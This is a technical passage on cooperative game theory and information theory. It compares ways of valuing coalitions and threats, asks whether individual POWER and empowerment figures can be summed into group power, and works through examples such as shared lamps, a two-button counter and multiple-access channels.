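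Both definitions let the outsiders do things no sensible outsider would do. For example, a firm that floods the market earns nothing itself. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, raised this objection for countries that pollute each other's air. They asked why countries outside an agreement would pollute as much as possible just to hurt its members, and why the members should expect it.

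The assumption also makes threats to leave so weak that they rule out almost no division of the total. The core of a game is the set of divisions under which no group could do better by leaving. Under alpha, the core of the three-firm example includes giving one firm all 36 and the other two nothing, because those two could count on nothing outside the cartel. Chander and Tulkens report that Mäler reached the same conclusion about a model of acid rain whose core contained every efficient outcome and so was useless for predicting an agreement.

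*Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) describes a milder form of pessimism for problems such as queueing, where one group's choices limit what remains for another. Outsiders choose first and pick whatever is best for themselves. If several options are equally good for them, the group assumes they will pick the one that leaves the group worst off.

### Outsiders who look after themselves

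Chander and Tulkens assumed that outsiders pursue their own interests instead of trying to hurt the group. Under their gamma function, the group acts as one player, every outsider acts alone, and the worth of the group is what it earns in the resulting equilibrium. When two of the three firms form a pair, the pair and the third firm compete as two single firms would. Each side produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each side earns 16.

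The two firms would have been better off acting separately, since they earned 18 in total that way. They cut their joint output from 6 to 4 to raise the price, but the third firm raised its output from 3 to 4 in response, and its profit rose from 9 to 16. Chander and Tulkens found similar free riding in their pollution model. When some countries agree to cut emissions, total emissions fall, but each outsider emits at least as much as before and ends up better off.

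Gamma makes leaving the cartel more attractive than alpha does, so fewer divisions of the profit are in the core. An equal split of 12 each is still in the core, because a lone firm could earn only 9 and a pair only 16 in total. For pollution, Chander and Tulkens proved that the core is not empty if the harm from extra pollution doesn't vary too much with the pollution level. They did so by constructing an agreement, with efficient emission levels and payments between countries, that no group would gain by leaving.

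Critics object to gamma's assumption that the outsiders split up. If one firm leaves the cartel and the other two stay together, the firm that leaves earns 16 instead of 9, and the cartel's total profit of 36 is too small to give all three firms 16. Carraro and Siniscalco, whom Chander and Tulkens discuss, assumed that the others stay together and concluded that only small groups of countries would cooperate. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge that a group is usually worth more when outsiders form groups of their own, so treating outsiders as separate individuals is somewhat pessimistic.

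Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defended the gamma assumption with a theory of how groups form, in which groups can merge or break apart freely and care about the final outcome. In the three-firm example, the outsiders would want to split up, because they earn 9 each if they separate and 8 each if they stay together. The case for gamma is weaker where outsiders gain by staying together, for example because a merger reduces their costs.

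Petrosyan and Zaccour introduced delta in *Time-Consistent Shapley Value Allocation of Pollution Cost Reduction* to save computing time. You calculate the equilibrium in which everyone acts separately, then hold the outsiders to their strategies from that equilibrium while the group maximizes its payoff. If two of the three firms pair up and the third keeps producing 3, the pair produces 4.5 at a price of 4.5 and earns 20.25.

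*A friendly computable characteristic function* (Reddy and Zaccour, 2014) explains how much time this saves. A climate model with 16 world regions has 65,535 possible groups. Under gamma, all but one require solving for a new equilibrium, in a model with more than a million variables. Under delta, only one equilibrium has to be solved, and the other groups require ordinary optimisation, which is much easier. *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) describes a function called eta that takes even less computation. Eta also uses precomputed strategies for the group's own members, so no further optimisation is needed.

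The drawback of delta is that it assumes the outsiders don't notice what the group has done. Once the pair has cut its output to 4.5, the third firm would do better to produce 3.75 than 3. Reddy and Zaccour proved that delta never gives a group less than gamma does in the class of pollution games that Chander and Tulkens studied. Both give a single player the same value, because the outsiders' best responses are then the ordinary equilibrium strategies. Delta also leaves fewer acceptable agreements, both in those games and among the three firms. For example, under gamma the cartel could give one firm 18 and the others 9 each, since the two poorer firms get 18 together and would earn only 16 if they left as a pair. Under delta they would expect to earn 20.25 as a pair, so they would leave.

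### How the outsiders are grouped

*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) gives a group's worth for every way outsiders could group together, rather than assuming one. A partition divides the players into separate groups, and a partition function gives the worth of each group in each partition. If all three firms are separate, each is worth 9. If two have merged, the pair and the lone firm are worth 16 each. If all three have merged, they are worth 36. A lone firm is therefore worth 9 or 16, depending on whether the other two have merged, and the partition function provides no rule for choosing between these values. The number of partitions also grows quickly with the number of players, reaching 115,975 for ten players.

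In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) work out within the model how the players would be grouped after some of them leave. In their example, four firms are negotiating a cartel, and two threaten to leave together. With the prices used here, that pair would earn 16 if the other two firms stayed together but only 9 if those two separated, so the strength of the threat depends on what the other two would do. The pair that leaves might also separate.

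Vohra and Ray start with everybody separate and work up to larger groups, checking at each stage whether a group can hold together given what its members could get by breaking away. For the three firms, this rules out the partition with one lone firm and a pair, because the pair has only 16 to share and each of its members could earn 9 by leaving. A firm that leaves the cartel therefore can't count on earning 16, so the cartel can survive with 12 each. This result agrees with gamma, but here the outsiders separate because it is in their interest, not because the method assumes they will. Vohra and Ray also show that in other games the threat of breakaways can prevent every efficient arrangement.

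### Threats and shares that sum to the total

None of these functions determines how the group should divide its total. Shapley proposed in 1953 to give each player the average of what they add to the groups they might join. These shares, the Shapley values, always sum to the total, but any flaw in the characteristic function also affects them. Shapley saw a problem with von Neumann and Morgenstern's function, which treats a threat that hurts only its target the same as one that hurts both sides.

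Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, illustrate this with a two-player game over a deal worth 6. Ben chooses between giving Ann 1 and keeping 5, or giving her 2 and keeping 4. At the same time, Ann decides whether to block the deal, which would leave both with nothing. Ann can guarantee herself 1 by letting the deal go ahead, but Ben can guarantee himself nothing, since she may block it. Using these guarantees, the Shapley value gives Ann 3.5 and Ben 2.5. But the two guarantees are calculated with Ann allowing the deal in her own case and blocking it in Ben's, and she cannot do both.

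Nash had suggested a different approach in 1953. Each player first announces what they will do if negotiations fail. They then cooperate to obtain the largest possible total $s$ and share the gain over the failure payoffs $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ equally. The first player receives

$$\tfrac12 s + \tfrac12(\pi_1 - \pi_2),$$

so only the difference between the failure payoffs matters. Ann's best threat is to block, which makes the difference 0 instead of −4 or −2, and each player gets 3. Now suppose blocking costs Ann 1 when Ben has chosen the split that is worse for her. Both players' guarantees are the same as before, so the Shapley value doesn't change. But the best difference Ann can secure is now −1, and the shares become 2.5 for her and 3.5 for Ben. Her threat is worth less because it would hurt her to carry it out.

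Harsanyi extended this idea to any number of players in 1963. He measured a group's threat power by how far its members can push their total payoff above the outsiders' total:

$$\delta(S) = \max_x \min_y \Big[\sum_{i \in S} g_i(x,y) - \sum_{i \notin S} g_i(x,y)\Big].$$

Whatever a group gains on this measure, the outsiders lose, a property that Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of threats*, used to adapt Shapley's method to threats. Their 2021 paper gives a simple formula for the resulting shares. To find player $i$'s value, take the average $\delta$ of all groups of each size that include $i$, and then average over the sizes from 1 to $n$:

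$$\varphi_i = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_{i,k}.$$

If production costs nothing and the cartel splits, either side can drive the price to zero, so neither can guarantee itself more profit than the other. The threat power of every lone firm and every pair is therefore 0, and that of all three firms together is 36, which gives each firm $(0 + 0 + 36)/3 = 12$.

The formula is more interesting if costs differ. Suppose a unit costs the first firm nothing, the second firm 2 and the third firm 4. The cartel can still earn 36 by letting the first firm do all the producing. Any firm can still flood the market, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's function gives every lone firm and pair a worth of 0, and the Shapley value is again 12 each. But a price war hurts the high-cost firms more. If the first firm fights the other two, it produces 6, the second firm produces 5, and the price falls to 1. The first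 firm earns 6 and the second loses 5, a difference of 11. The first firm's threat power is likewise 20 together with the second firm and 11 together with the third. Its value is

$$\tfrac13\Big(11 + \tfrac{20+11}{2} + 36\Big) \approx 20.83.$$

The second firm gets 9.83 and the third 5.33, which brings the total to 36.

Kohlberg and Neyman also value the position of an official who can approve or forbid a large number of equally profitable projects. The official earns nothing directly from the projects, but the power to forbid them is worth about a quarter of their total profit in bribes. Two officials can extract about 42% between them if both must approve, but only about 8% if either one's approval is enough. A worst-case figure for the project owners would be zero both with a single official and with two who must both approve, even though the two officials together are in a much stronger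 position than the single one.

These shares sum to the total because Kohlberg and Neyman take as an axiom that the players reach the largest possible total, though they acknowledge that other theorists reject this. Another axiom requires a player's value in two unrelated games combined to equal the sum of their values in each. A third gives everyone zero if no group has any threat power and there is nothing to gain by cooperating. Only one formula satisfies these axioms along with others about interchangeable players and players who affect nothing. The solution also depends on players being able to transfer payoffs freely, since the cartel's second and third firms produce nothing and receive only side payments.

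The formula counts threats that nobody would want to carry out. In the game without agreements, Ann would let the deal through even if she got only 1, because blocking it would leave her with nothing. Kohlberg and Neyman accept this because they think negotiators can't ignore such a threat. But for Vohra and Ray, a group's threat to leave affects the division only if leaving would get its members more than they would otherwise receive. An experiment gives some support for counting threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. In *Modeling Strategic Threats*, Sakurai (1990) found that Harsanyi's function described the results significantly better than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This is evidence about how people bargain over payoffs, but it doesn't show that someone who could make such a threat always has more power.

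### What carries over to power

Game theory's assumptions about outsiders carry over to empowerment almost unchanged. Alpha and beta correspond to the worst-case assumption, gamma to the best-response assumption, and delta to a fixed policy taken from an equilibrium. Gamma and delta agree for a single player, so the usual way of calculating Ann's power from an equilibrium can be read as either. They differ when Ann acts together with somebody else.

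Partition functions add the question of whether the others act together, which doesn't arise with only two people. Suppose Ann's lamp works only while Ben's switch and Dan's switch are in the same position. Each man has his switch up half the time, and Ann can't see either switch. If the men choose separately, the lamp works half the time and she has 0.32 bits of empowerment. If they coordinate so that their switches always match, she has 1 bit. Each man's policy is the same in both cases, so a model that predicts everybody's behaviour one person at a time can miss most of Ann's power.

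Side payments do not carry over to empowerment. Suppose a working lamp is worth 1 to Ann, and Ben, who gains nothing from it, controls the master switch. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula gives each of them 1/2, because Ann would pay Ben half the lamp's worth to leave the switch on. If the lamp instead gives Ann 1 bit of control, she can't hand Ben half a bit in the same way. She could let him decide when the lamp is lit, but his gain would depend on what he can see and do, and might not equal her loss. The formula still produces shares with the right sum when applied to bits, but nobody would have those amounts of control.

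The value can also be positive for a player who cannot act. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players must coordinate to produce a good result for all three, and the third has no choices to make. After paying the other two not to spoil the result, the third player has a value of about 1.56 out of a total of 6, but zero empowerment. A measure of power ought to distinguish the ability to act from being well placed to benefit from what others do.

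Aumann's approach without side payments suits power better because it keeps a separate number for each member. It would give the combinations of individual power that a group of people can secure together, such as 1 bit for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, or the reverse. The drawback is that such a set provides no single total to divide. *The Power of a Coalition* proposes a measure under which a group's power and the outsiders' power always add up to the same total, but the measure requires information about the players' bargaining abilities, moral codes and expectations. Much of that information concerns how the players would treat each other, which the modeller had hoped to avoid assuming.

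## Can the individual figures be added?

On the two-button counter, Ann has 1 bit of empowerment if Ben is idle, and Ben has 1 bit if Ann is idle. Both figures are correct, but they can't be added, because each assumes the other person does nothing. The display has only three readings, so even one person pressing both buttons could have at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, not 2.

A sum of individual figures can still be valid as an exact measure of what the group can achieve, as an upper or lower limit on it, or only as a way to rank situations from better to worse.

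Ranking options is the least demanding use of a sum. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, one version of the AI assistant maximises the user's empowerment plus the bystander's, as van der Heiden and colleagues proposed in 2020. (The paper calls this sum "joint empowerment", a term that otherwise means the empowerment of a group treated as one actor.) The experimenters tested this version in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all the layouts, the user's reward fell and the bystander's rose. The assistant needs only one number per option, not a measure of what the two people could do together. The sum provides that number by treating a bit lost by the user as equal in value to a bit gained by the bystander.

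But a ranking by sums can differ from a ranking by what the group can do. If Ann and Ben each have their own lamp, with a switch that works correctly three times out of four, each has 0.19 bits and together they have 0.38. If they share the staircase lamp instead, and each sets a switch by a coin toss the other can't see, each has 0 bits, but together they control the light completely and have 1 bit. Adding the individual figures therefore ranks the two faulty lamps higher, even though the pair has more empowerment with the staircase lamp.

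### POWER when everyone's policy is fixed

The clearest theorem about such sums concerns POWER. Stavrianos formulated it, and published it with Turner as *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), under the usernames midco and TurnTrout. Each player $i$ starts with a type $t_i$, which determines how much they like each outcome. Everyone then acts at the same moment, following a policy $\sigma_i$ that may depend on their own type. Let $f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})$ be the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$ when the others follow their policies $\sigma_{-i}$. Then

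$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

This is the best that player $i$ could do on average by changing only their own behaviour. Now let $U_i(\sigma)$ be the reward the player actually expects from following $\sigma_i$. An average over actions can't exceed the best action, so $\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \ge U_i(\sigma)$ for every player, and therefore

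$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \;\ge\; \sum_i U_i(\sigma).$$

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$, so the right-hand side is $c$ and the individual POWERs sum to at least $c$. They sum to exactly $c$ only if every player is choosing a best action for every type they might have, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 if the sides match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ. (The staircase lamp becomes this game if Ann wants the light off and Ben wants it on.) Each player has only one possible reward function, so no averaging is needed.

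| Ann's policy | Ben's policy | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Coin toss | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Exactly one player wins each round, so the total reward is 1 in every row. In the top row, Ann is already winning, and Ben could win by switching to tails. Both therefore have a POWER of 1, although they can't both win. In the bottom row, which is the equilibrium, neither can improve on an even chance of winning.

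The inequality does not require a constant-sum game. Call the difference between a player's POWER and their actual expected reward their unilateral gain, $\delta_i(\sigma)$. In any game,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \sum_i U_i(\sigma) + \sum_i \delta_i(\sigma).$$

So the sum exceeds the total that the players receive by exactly the combined amount each could gain by changing policy alone. Researchers who train game-playing programs use this excess to measure how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for such research, calls it NashConv. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls the same kind of measure NashD and confirms that it is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general when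 there are more than two players, but computing the unilateral gains takes only one best reply per player. A modeller can therefore calculate how much of a POWER total comes from these gains without finding an equilibrium.

Even then, the total describes what the players get under these policies, which can be less than they could get together. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two people each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4, giving 1.5 expected successes, the highest total available. But each could succeed for certain by defecting while the other cooperates, so their POWERs add up to 2, which is more than the pair can achieve. In the equilibrium where only one defects, the POWERs are 1 and 1/3. Their sum, about 1.33, matches the expected successes in that equilibrium but is less than the 1.5 they would get if both cooperated.

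Turner later added a warning to the post that treating reward functions as specifying an AI's goals is a misconception, because rewards in training shape a system without necessarily becoming its goals. The theorem still holds, since it only requires a number for how good each outcome is, wherever that number comes from.

### Does worse play mean more power?

Turner did not believe the theorem at first. In the comments under the post, he recalls expecting the POWERs in a constant-sum game to add up to the same number whatever the players did. Another commenter, adamShimi, suggested that Turner had been thinking of POWER as a player's chance of winning. POWER instead measures how well a player could do with everything else held fixed, and several players can each have a lot to gain by moving alone.

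Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the consequence that "the total collective Power is greater the worse everybody plays". He accepted that good play by one side hurts the other, but he didn't think incompetent players should count as collectively powerful when their incompetence doesn't leave them better off as a group. He suggested using "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total power in a zero-sum game, so that total useful power would stay fixed.

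Turner replied that it would be misleading to force a quantity to add up to a constant when it doesn't do so by itself. He also accepted the conclusion that total POWER is lower when players are better, because they leave fewer mistakes to exploit. He thought that if this sounds odd, the intuition is at fault, but Kokotajlo was not persuaded.

The middle row of the table supports Turner on shares. Ann's share of the total there is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3. Ann wins half the time, and would still win half the time if she showed tails, so 1/3 is neither what she gets nor what she could get. But Kokotajlo is right that the unadjusted total isn't a collective power. The 2 in the top row includes the same win twice, once because Ann has it and once because Ben could take it. Stavrianos makes this point when explaining the theorem, describing a reward that one player loses by mistake as "double-counted".

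Stavrianos also notes in the comments that playing better doesn't change your own POWER and only lowers your opponents'. In Ann and Ben's game, each player's POWER depends on how predictable the other is. If Ann switches from always showing heads to tossing a coin, Ben's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2 and hers doesn't change.

Bad play is linked to high totals only when the players are in conflict. Suppose a strongbox opens only if Ann and Ben both turn their keys, and each gets 1 if it opens. If both turn their keys, each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If they play badly and neither turns a key, neither can open the box by changing alone, so the sum is 0.

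The strongbox also bears on two conjectures in the post. The first, which Stavrianos calls power-scarcity, is that gaining POWER tends to come at somebody else's expense. When a commenter asked whether this holds outside constant-sum games, he answered that they had proved only limiting cases. The strongbox is an exception, because both players gain POWER when both start turning their keys. The second conjecture is that if all players have identical rewards, the sum of their POWERs equals the sum of what each would have if everyone else did exactly as that player wished. The latter sum is 2 for the strongbox. The players reach it if both turn their keys, but leaving both keys alone is also an equilibrium, and their POWERs then sum to 0. The conjecture therefore also requires that the players have settled on the best policies available.

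### Guarantees can all be kept at once

Worst-case figures are better suited to adding, because their sum is a lower bound on the total expected reward the group can attain. Let $v_i$ be the expected reward that player $i$ can guarantee with some policy, whatever the others do. If all players follow their guaranteeing policies at the same time, each gets at least $v_i$ in expectation, so the group's expected total is at least $\sum_i v_i$.

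The argument also applies to POWER when rewards vary, because each person can choose the guaranteeing policy for the reward function they turn out to have. The totals below are for Ann and Ben on the counter, when their rewards are independent and uniform and neither sees the other's button.

| How the total arises | Ann and Ben together |
|---|---|
| Sum of their worst-case POWERs | 1.00 |
| Total reward in equilibrium | 1.17 |
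| Total if they jointly pick the display with the highest combined reward | 1.35 |

The floor can be far below what the group can do. Neither person can guarantee that the strongbox will open, so their guarantees add up to 0, although together they can always open it. In matching pennies the floor is exact, because each player can guarantee 1/2 and the total available is 1.

The proof depends on these being guarantees, not just outcomes that the others can't prevent. If Ann sees Ben's coin before she shows hers, he can't prevent her from winning, so her figure is 1. His figure is also 1 if he sees her coin first. These figures add up to 2, but that total can't be achieved because Ann and Ben can't both move last. The proof fails at the step where everybody follows their policy at once, since each policy here requires seeing the other player's move first.

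By the same reasoning, everyone can have at least their worst-case figure for goal-attainment power at the same time, since a person's figure rises whenever their chance of reaching any goal does. But it doesn't follow that the sum of the figures measures anything the group can do. Expected rewards add up to an expected total reward, but goal-attainment power is the logarithm of a sum of squares, so adding people's figures amounts to multiplying those sums.

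### Two inequalities for bits

Suppose Ann and Ben choose their actions $A$ and $B$ independently and read the same display $O$. Under their current policies, Ann's influence is $I(A;O)$ if Ben's action is unseen and $I(A;O \mid B)$ if it is known. Their joint influence is $I(A,B;O)$.

Information theory's chain rule splits the joint figure into steps:

$$I(A,B;O) = I(A;O) + I(B;O \mid A).$$

Knowing Ann's action can't reduce Ben's measured influence if the two act independently. To see this, note that the display and Ann's action together reveal at least as much about Ben's action as the display alone. Her action by itself reveals nothing about his, so whatever the pair reveals is $I(B;O \mid A)$. Hence $I(B;O) \le I(B;O \mid A)$, and the same holds with the names exchanged. Putting these into the chain rule gives

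$$I(A;O) + I(B;O) \;\le\; I(A,B;O) \;\le\; I(A;O \mid B) + I(B;O \mid A).$$

The unseen figures therefore add up to at most the joint information, and the known figures to at least that much. If Ann and Ben both toss coins, the results are:

| Device | Sum with the other unseen | Joint information | Sum with the other known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate lamps | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two-button counter | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
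| Staircase lamp | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With two people, the joint figure is always halfway between the two sums. It differs from each sum by $I(A;B \mid O)$, which is how much someone who has already read the display learns about Ben's action from Ann's. With the counter, they learn something only when the display shows 1, which happens half the time, so each gap is 0.5 bits. With the staircase lamp, they always learn the position of Ben's switch, so each gap is 1 bit. With separate lamps, they learn nothing, so the individual figures add exactly.

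The inequalities still hold for larger groups, but the halfway rule does not. If three people each have a switch that reverses the same lamp, their unseen figures add up to 0 bits, their joint information is 1 bit, and their known figures add up to 3 bits. With a hundred such people, the known figures add up to 100 bits, while the joint information is still 1 bit.

Each condition in the proof is necessary. All the terms must refer to the same policies, and the idle figures at the start of this section could add up to 2 bits because they did not. Ann's 1 bit was what she *could* convey by tossing a coin while Ben did nothing, and Ben's was what he could convey while she did nothing. If both are idle, neither conveys anything, so the 2 bits consist entirely of unilateral gains, as POWER totals do when the players are far from equilibrium. At an equilibrium of empowerment maximisers, those gains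 are zero, so the unseen empowerments add up to no more than the joint information.

People also have to act independently. Suppose Ann and Ben both copy the same coin, so that either both press or neither does. The display reads 2 or 0, which shows exactly what each person did. The unseen figures are 1 bit each, but Ann and Ben together convey only 1 bit because the same coin determines both actions. The known figures are 0 because each person's action adds nothing once the other's is known. The order is now reversed, with the unseen figures adding up to 2 bits, the joint figure at 1 bit and the known figures adding up to 0. A modeller who adds up the influence of people who all follow the same habit or instructions can therefore count one source of influence many times.

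The upper limit depends on the display being shared. If Ann's button lights only Ben's display and his lights only hers, neither can affect what they themselves see, so all the individual figures are 0, but somebody reading both displays would get 2 bits. The lower inequality still holds with separate displays, provided the joint information covers everything that either person sees. It therefore applies to the pendulums and flocks of Shah and colleagues, where each agent senses only its own state. The sum of their equilibrium figures is a lower limit on what the agents jointly convey, but knowing the other agents' actions wouldn't make the sum an upper limit.

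Worst-case empowerments also give a lower bound. If Ann and Ben both follow their guaranteeing policies without seeing each other's actions, each conveys at least their guaranteed number of bits, so by the lower inequality they jointly convey at least the sum. On the counter, this guarantees 1 bit out of 1.5.

### Taking people in order

The chain rule also provides a sum that is always exact. On the counter, if we measure Ann's influence with Ben unseen and then Ben's with Ann known, we get $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ bits. Starting with Ben gives him 0.5 and Ann 1. For $n$ people, the rule is

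$$I(A_1,\dots,A_n;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(A_k;O \mid A_1,\dots,A_{k-1}).$$

The total doesn't depend on the order, but each person's share does. On the staircase lamp, whoever comes last gets the whole bit and the other person gets nothing, even though their switches are alike. Averaging over all orders removes this arbitrary difference, giving Ann and Ben 0.75 bits each on the counter and 0.5 bits each on the staircase lamp. Each of the three people who share a lamp gets 1/3 of a bit.

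These shares correspond to rates at which people can actually send messages. Suppose Ann and Ben use the counter over many rounds to send separate messages to Carol, who watches the display. Carol first works out Ann's message, treating Ben's presses as noise, which lets Ann send 0.5 bits per round. Once Carol has the whole message, she knows when Ann pressed, so she can subtract those presses from the display and read Ben's exactly. This lets Ben send 1 bit per round. If Ann and Ben swap roles halfway through, each averages 0.75 bits per round. El Gamal and Kim (2010) call these two techniques successive cancellation and time sharing in *Lecture Notes on Network Information Theory*, where they summarize how information theorists solved the multiple-access channel.

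The solution is a capacity region, the set of all pairs of rates at which both senders can communicate reliably at the same time. For given independent policies, it contains the pairs that satisfy

$$R_A \le I(A;O \mid B), \qquad R_B \le I(B;O \mid A), \qquad R_A + R_B \le I(A,B;O).$$

*Homologous Codes for Multiple Access Channels* (Sen and Kim, 2018) uses the counter and the staircase lamp as its two examples. With the lamp, Ann and Ben can divide 1 bit between them however they like. With the counter, each can have up to 1 bit, but together they can have no more than 1.5, and the paper constructs codes that come as close as desired to 0.75 bits each.

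This definition allows a small chance of error. The exact region for the counter is harder to find if Carol must never make a mistake. It was still unknown according to a 2014 paper on error-free communication over the binary adder channel, an engineering name for the counter, and the best known codes reached a total of about 1.318 bits per round. The total of 1.5 bits therefore applies to long-run communication with a small chance of error, and Ann and Ben may have to send less if every message must arrive intact.

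Madiman (2008), in *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory*, connects capacity regions to the theory of group values. He defines a group's worth as the information it can convey when the actions of everyone outside it are known. On the counter, Ann and Ben are worth 1 bit each alone, and the pair is worth 1.5 bits. The average over orders is then the Shapley value. Because a person adds less to a larger group, this value always lies within the capacity region for the chosen policies. If Ben might drop out, the best division is uneven, with 1 bit for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, because Ann then already has the most she could have alone and needs to change nothing when he leaves. Madiman proves this for any number of senders on a radio channel who may drop out in a known order.

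All of this assumes that the receiver wants every message and nobody interferes on purpose. In *A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel* (La and Anantharam, 2003), groups of radio users can threaten to jam the channel to argue for a larger share. Suppose Ann's signal is 15 times as strong as the background noise and Ben's is 4 times as strong. Together they can send $\tfrac12\log_2 20 \approx 2.16$ bits. If Ben jams, Ann can still send 1 bit. If Ann jams, Ben can send nothing, because under the formula Madiman reports, no message gets through when the jammer is stronger than the sender. The amounts that Ann and Ben can each send despite jamming therefore add up to 1 bit, less than half of what they can send together.

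Averaging over orders gives Ann 1.50 bits and Ben 0.66 if we ignore jamming when computing a group's worth, and 1.58 and 0.58 if we account for it. Both pairs have the same sum, so we can't tell whether the shares are right by checking that they add up to the total. With more users, the second method can give a group less than it could secure against jammers. La and Anantharam propose a different division under which, among other things, no user envies another.

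### What coordination adds

The counter's 1.5 bits are still less than the $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits that one person could have by controlling both buttons. Capdepuy and colleagues examined this difference in their 2012 paper. The lower figure is the most that Ann and Ben can convey if they act independently, and the higher one is their joint empowerment. They can reach the higher figure only if the display shows each number a third of the time. This requires them to make the same choice two times in three, which they can't do without some way to coordinate.

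Ann and Ben need only a little coordination. Measured as the information that Ann's action carries about Ben's, it is 0.082 bits, while the gain is 0.085. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the coordination, and wrote that it was not clear why it did. On the counter, coordination makes Ann and Ben's pairs of actions more predictable, which reduces their variety by 0.082 bits. But it also makes a reading of 1 appear a third of the time instead of half. This is the only ambiguous reading, and it leaves 1 bit of doubt about who pressed, so the average ambiguity falls by 0.167 bits. The net gain is $0.167 - 0.082 = 0.085$ bits.

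In a numerical search over a grid of probabilities, covering about 1.5 million possible devices with two actions per person and four outcomes, coordination never more than doubled the joint information. This suggests a general limit on such gains but doesn't prove one.

A shared signal does not help Ann and Ben convey more information about their own choices. Suppose both see a signal $C$ before they act, and it is the only thing that links their actions. For any given value of the signal, their choices are independent, so $I(A,B;O \mid C)$ can't exceed 1.5 bits on the counter. Any joint empowerment above that comes from the signal. If Ann and Ben simply obey it, all 1.58 bits belong to whoever sends it. Joint empowerment is therefore not always power that the members have as individuals, and a group under perfect command can have as much of it as a group of free people who coordinate well.

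Coordination does not help on some devices. On two separate lamps, it only reduces variety. On the staircase lamp, Ann and Ben already convey the full bit without coordinating, although sharing information about each other's actions lets them take turns controlling the light.

Capdepuy and colleagues tested a more physical case with two agents on a row of cells. The agents move at the same time and see where both end up. If each can only go left or right, together they convey 2 bits from every starting position tested, with or without coordination. The four pairs of moves lead to four different results, even if the agents start side by side and can block each other. Each agent's move can therefore be worked out from the outcome, so each has 1 bit and the figures add exactly. When the agents can also stay put, the results depend on how far apart they start.

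| Starting position, with three moves each | Independent | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One empty cell between them | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
| Two empty cells between them | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

Agents that are two cells apart can't collide in a single step, so each has $\log_2 3$ bits whatever the other does. When the agents are side by side, several pairs of moves leave both where they were, so the outcome no longer reveals which move each one tried. Their individual figures can still add up. If each agent moves away from the other half the time and divides the rest equally between its other two moves, each has 1.25 bits with the other unseen, and the sum is exactly the 2.5 bits they convey when acting independently. But they could convey more by coordinating, so even an exact sum may fall short of what the group could do as one actor.

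### Why bits add across worlds but not across people

Logarithms make power add up when possibilities multiply. Suppose Ann has the counter in her kitchen, with a Ben who tosses coins, and a reliable four-colour dial in her garage, and neither affects the other. Each of her combined goals pairs a display with a colour. Her chance of attaining both parts is the product of the separate chances, so the sum in the formula for goal-attainment power factorises:

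$$\sum_{g_1,g_2} \big(C_{g_1} C_{g_2}\big)^{\zeta} = \Big(\sum_{g_1} C_{g_1}^{\,\zeta}\Big)\Big(\sum_{g_2} C_{g_2}^{\,\zeta}\Big).$$

At $\zeta = 2$, the factors are 0.75 for the counter and 4 for the dial, and their product is 3. The logarithm of the product is 1.58 bits, the sum of the individual logarithms, −0.42 and 2. Heitzig and Potham require this additivity in an axiom they call composition additivity. The axiom applies only if the two situations do not interact, everyone's policies in one are independent of those in the other, and every combined goal is a simple conjunction.

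The same factorisation works for two people with separate lamps. If the pair's goals are the four combinations of lamp states, their collective figure is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the sum of each person's 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power this way, through its collective ability to attain collective goals.

On a shared counter, the pair's possible goals are the three possible displays. They can bring about any of these with certainty, so their collective figure is 1.58 bits. Their individual figures add up to 2 bits if each person assumes the other is idle, −0.83 bits if both toss coins, and 0 bits if both follow one of the conventions for getting a 1. None of these sums matches the collective figure, because Ann and Ben no longer have separate sets of possibilities that can be multiplied together. They share one display, so each person's chances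 depend on what the other does.

A separate obstacle appears when a planner wants a single score for a whole population. Heitzig and Potham demand composition additivity of their population score only when there is a single person, and note that they can't demand it for several. Their reason isn't that people interact. The score gives more weight to people with little power, and it combines individual figures in a way that isn't linear:

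$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is person $h$'s goal-attainment power and $\xi > 0$ sets how much inequality matters. Suppose $\xi = 1$. In the workshop, Ann has 2 bits and Ben has 0. In the garden, Ben has 2 bits and Ann has 0. Each place on its own scores $-\log_2 1.25 \approx -0.32$, which makes −0.64 for both. Taken together, the two places give each person 2 bits, and the score is 1.

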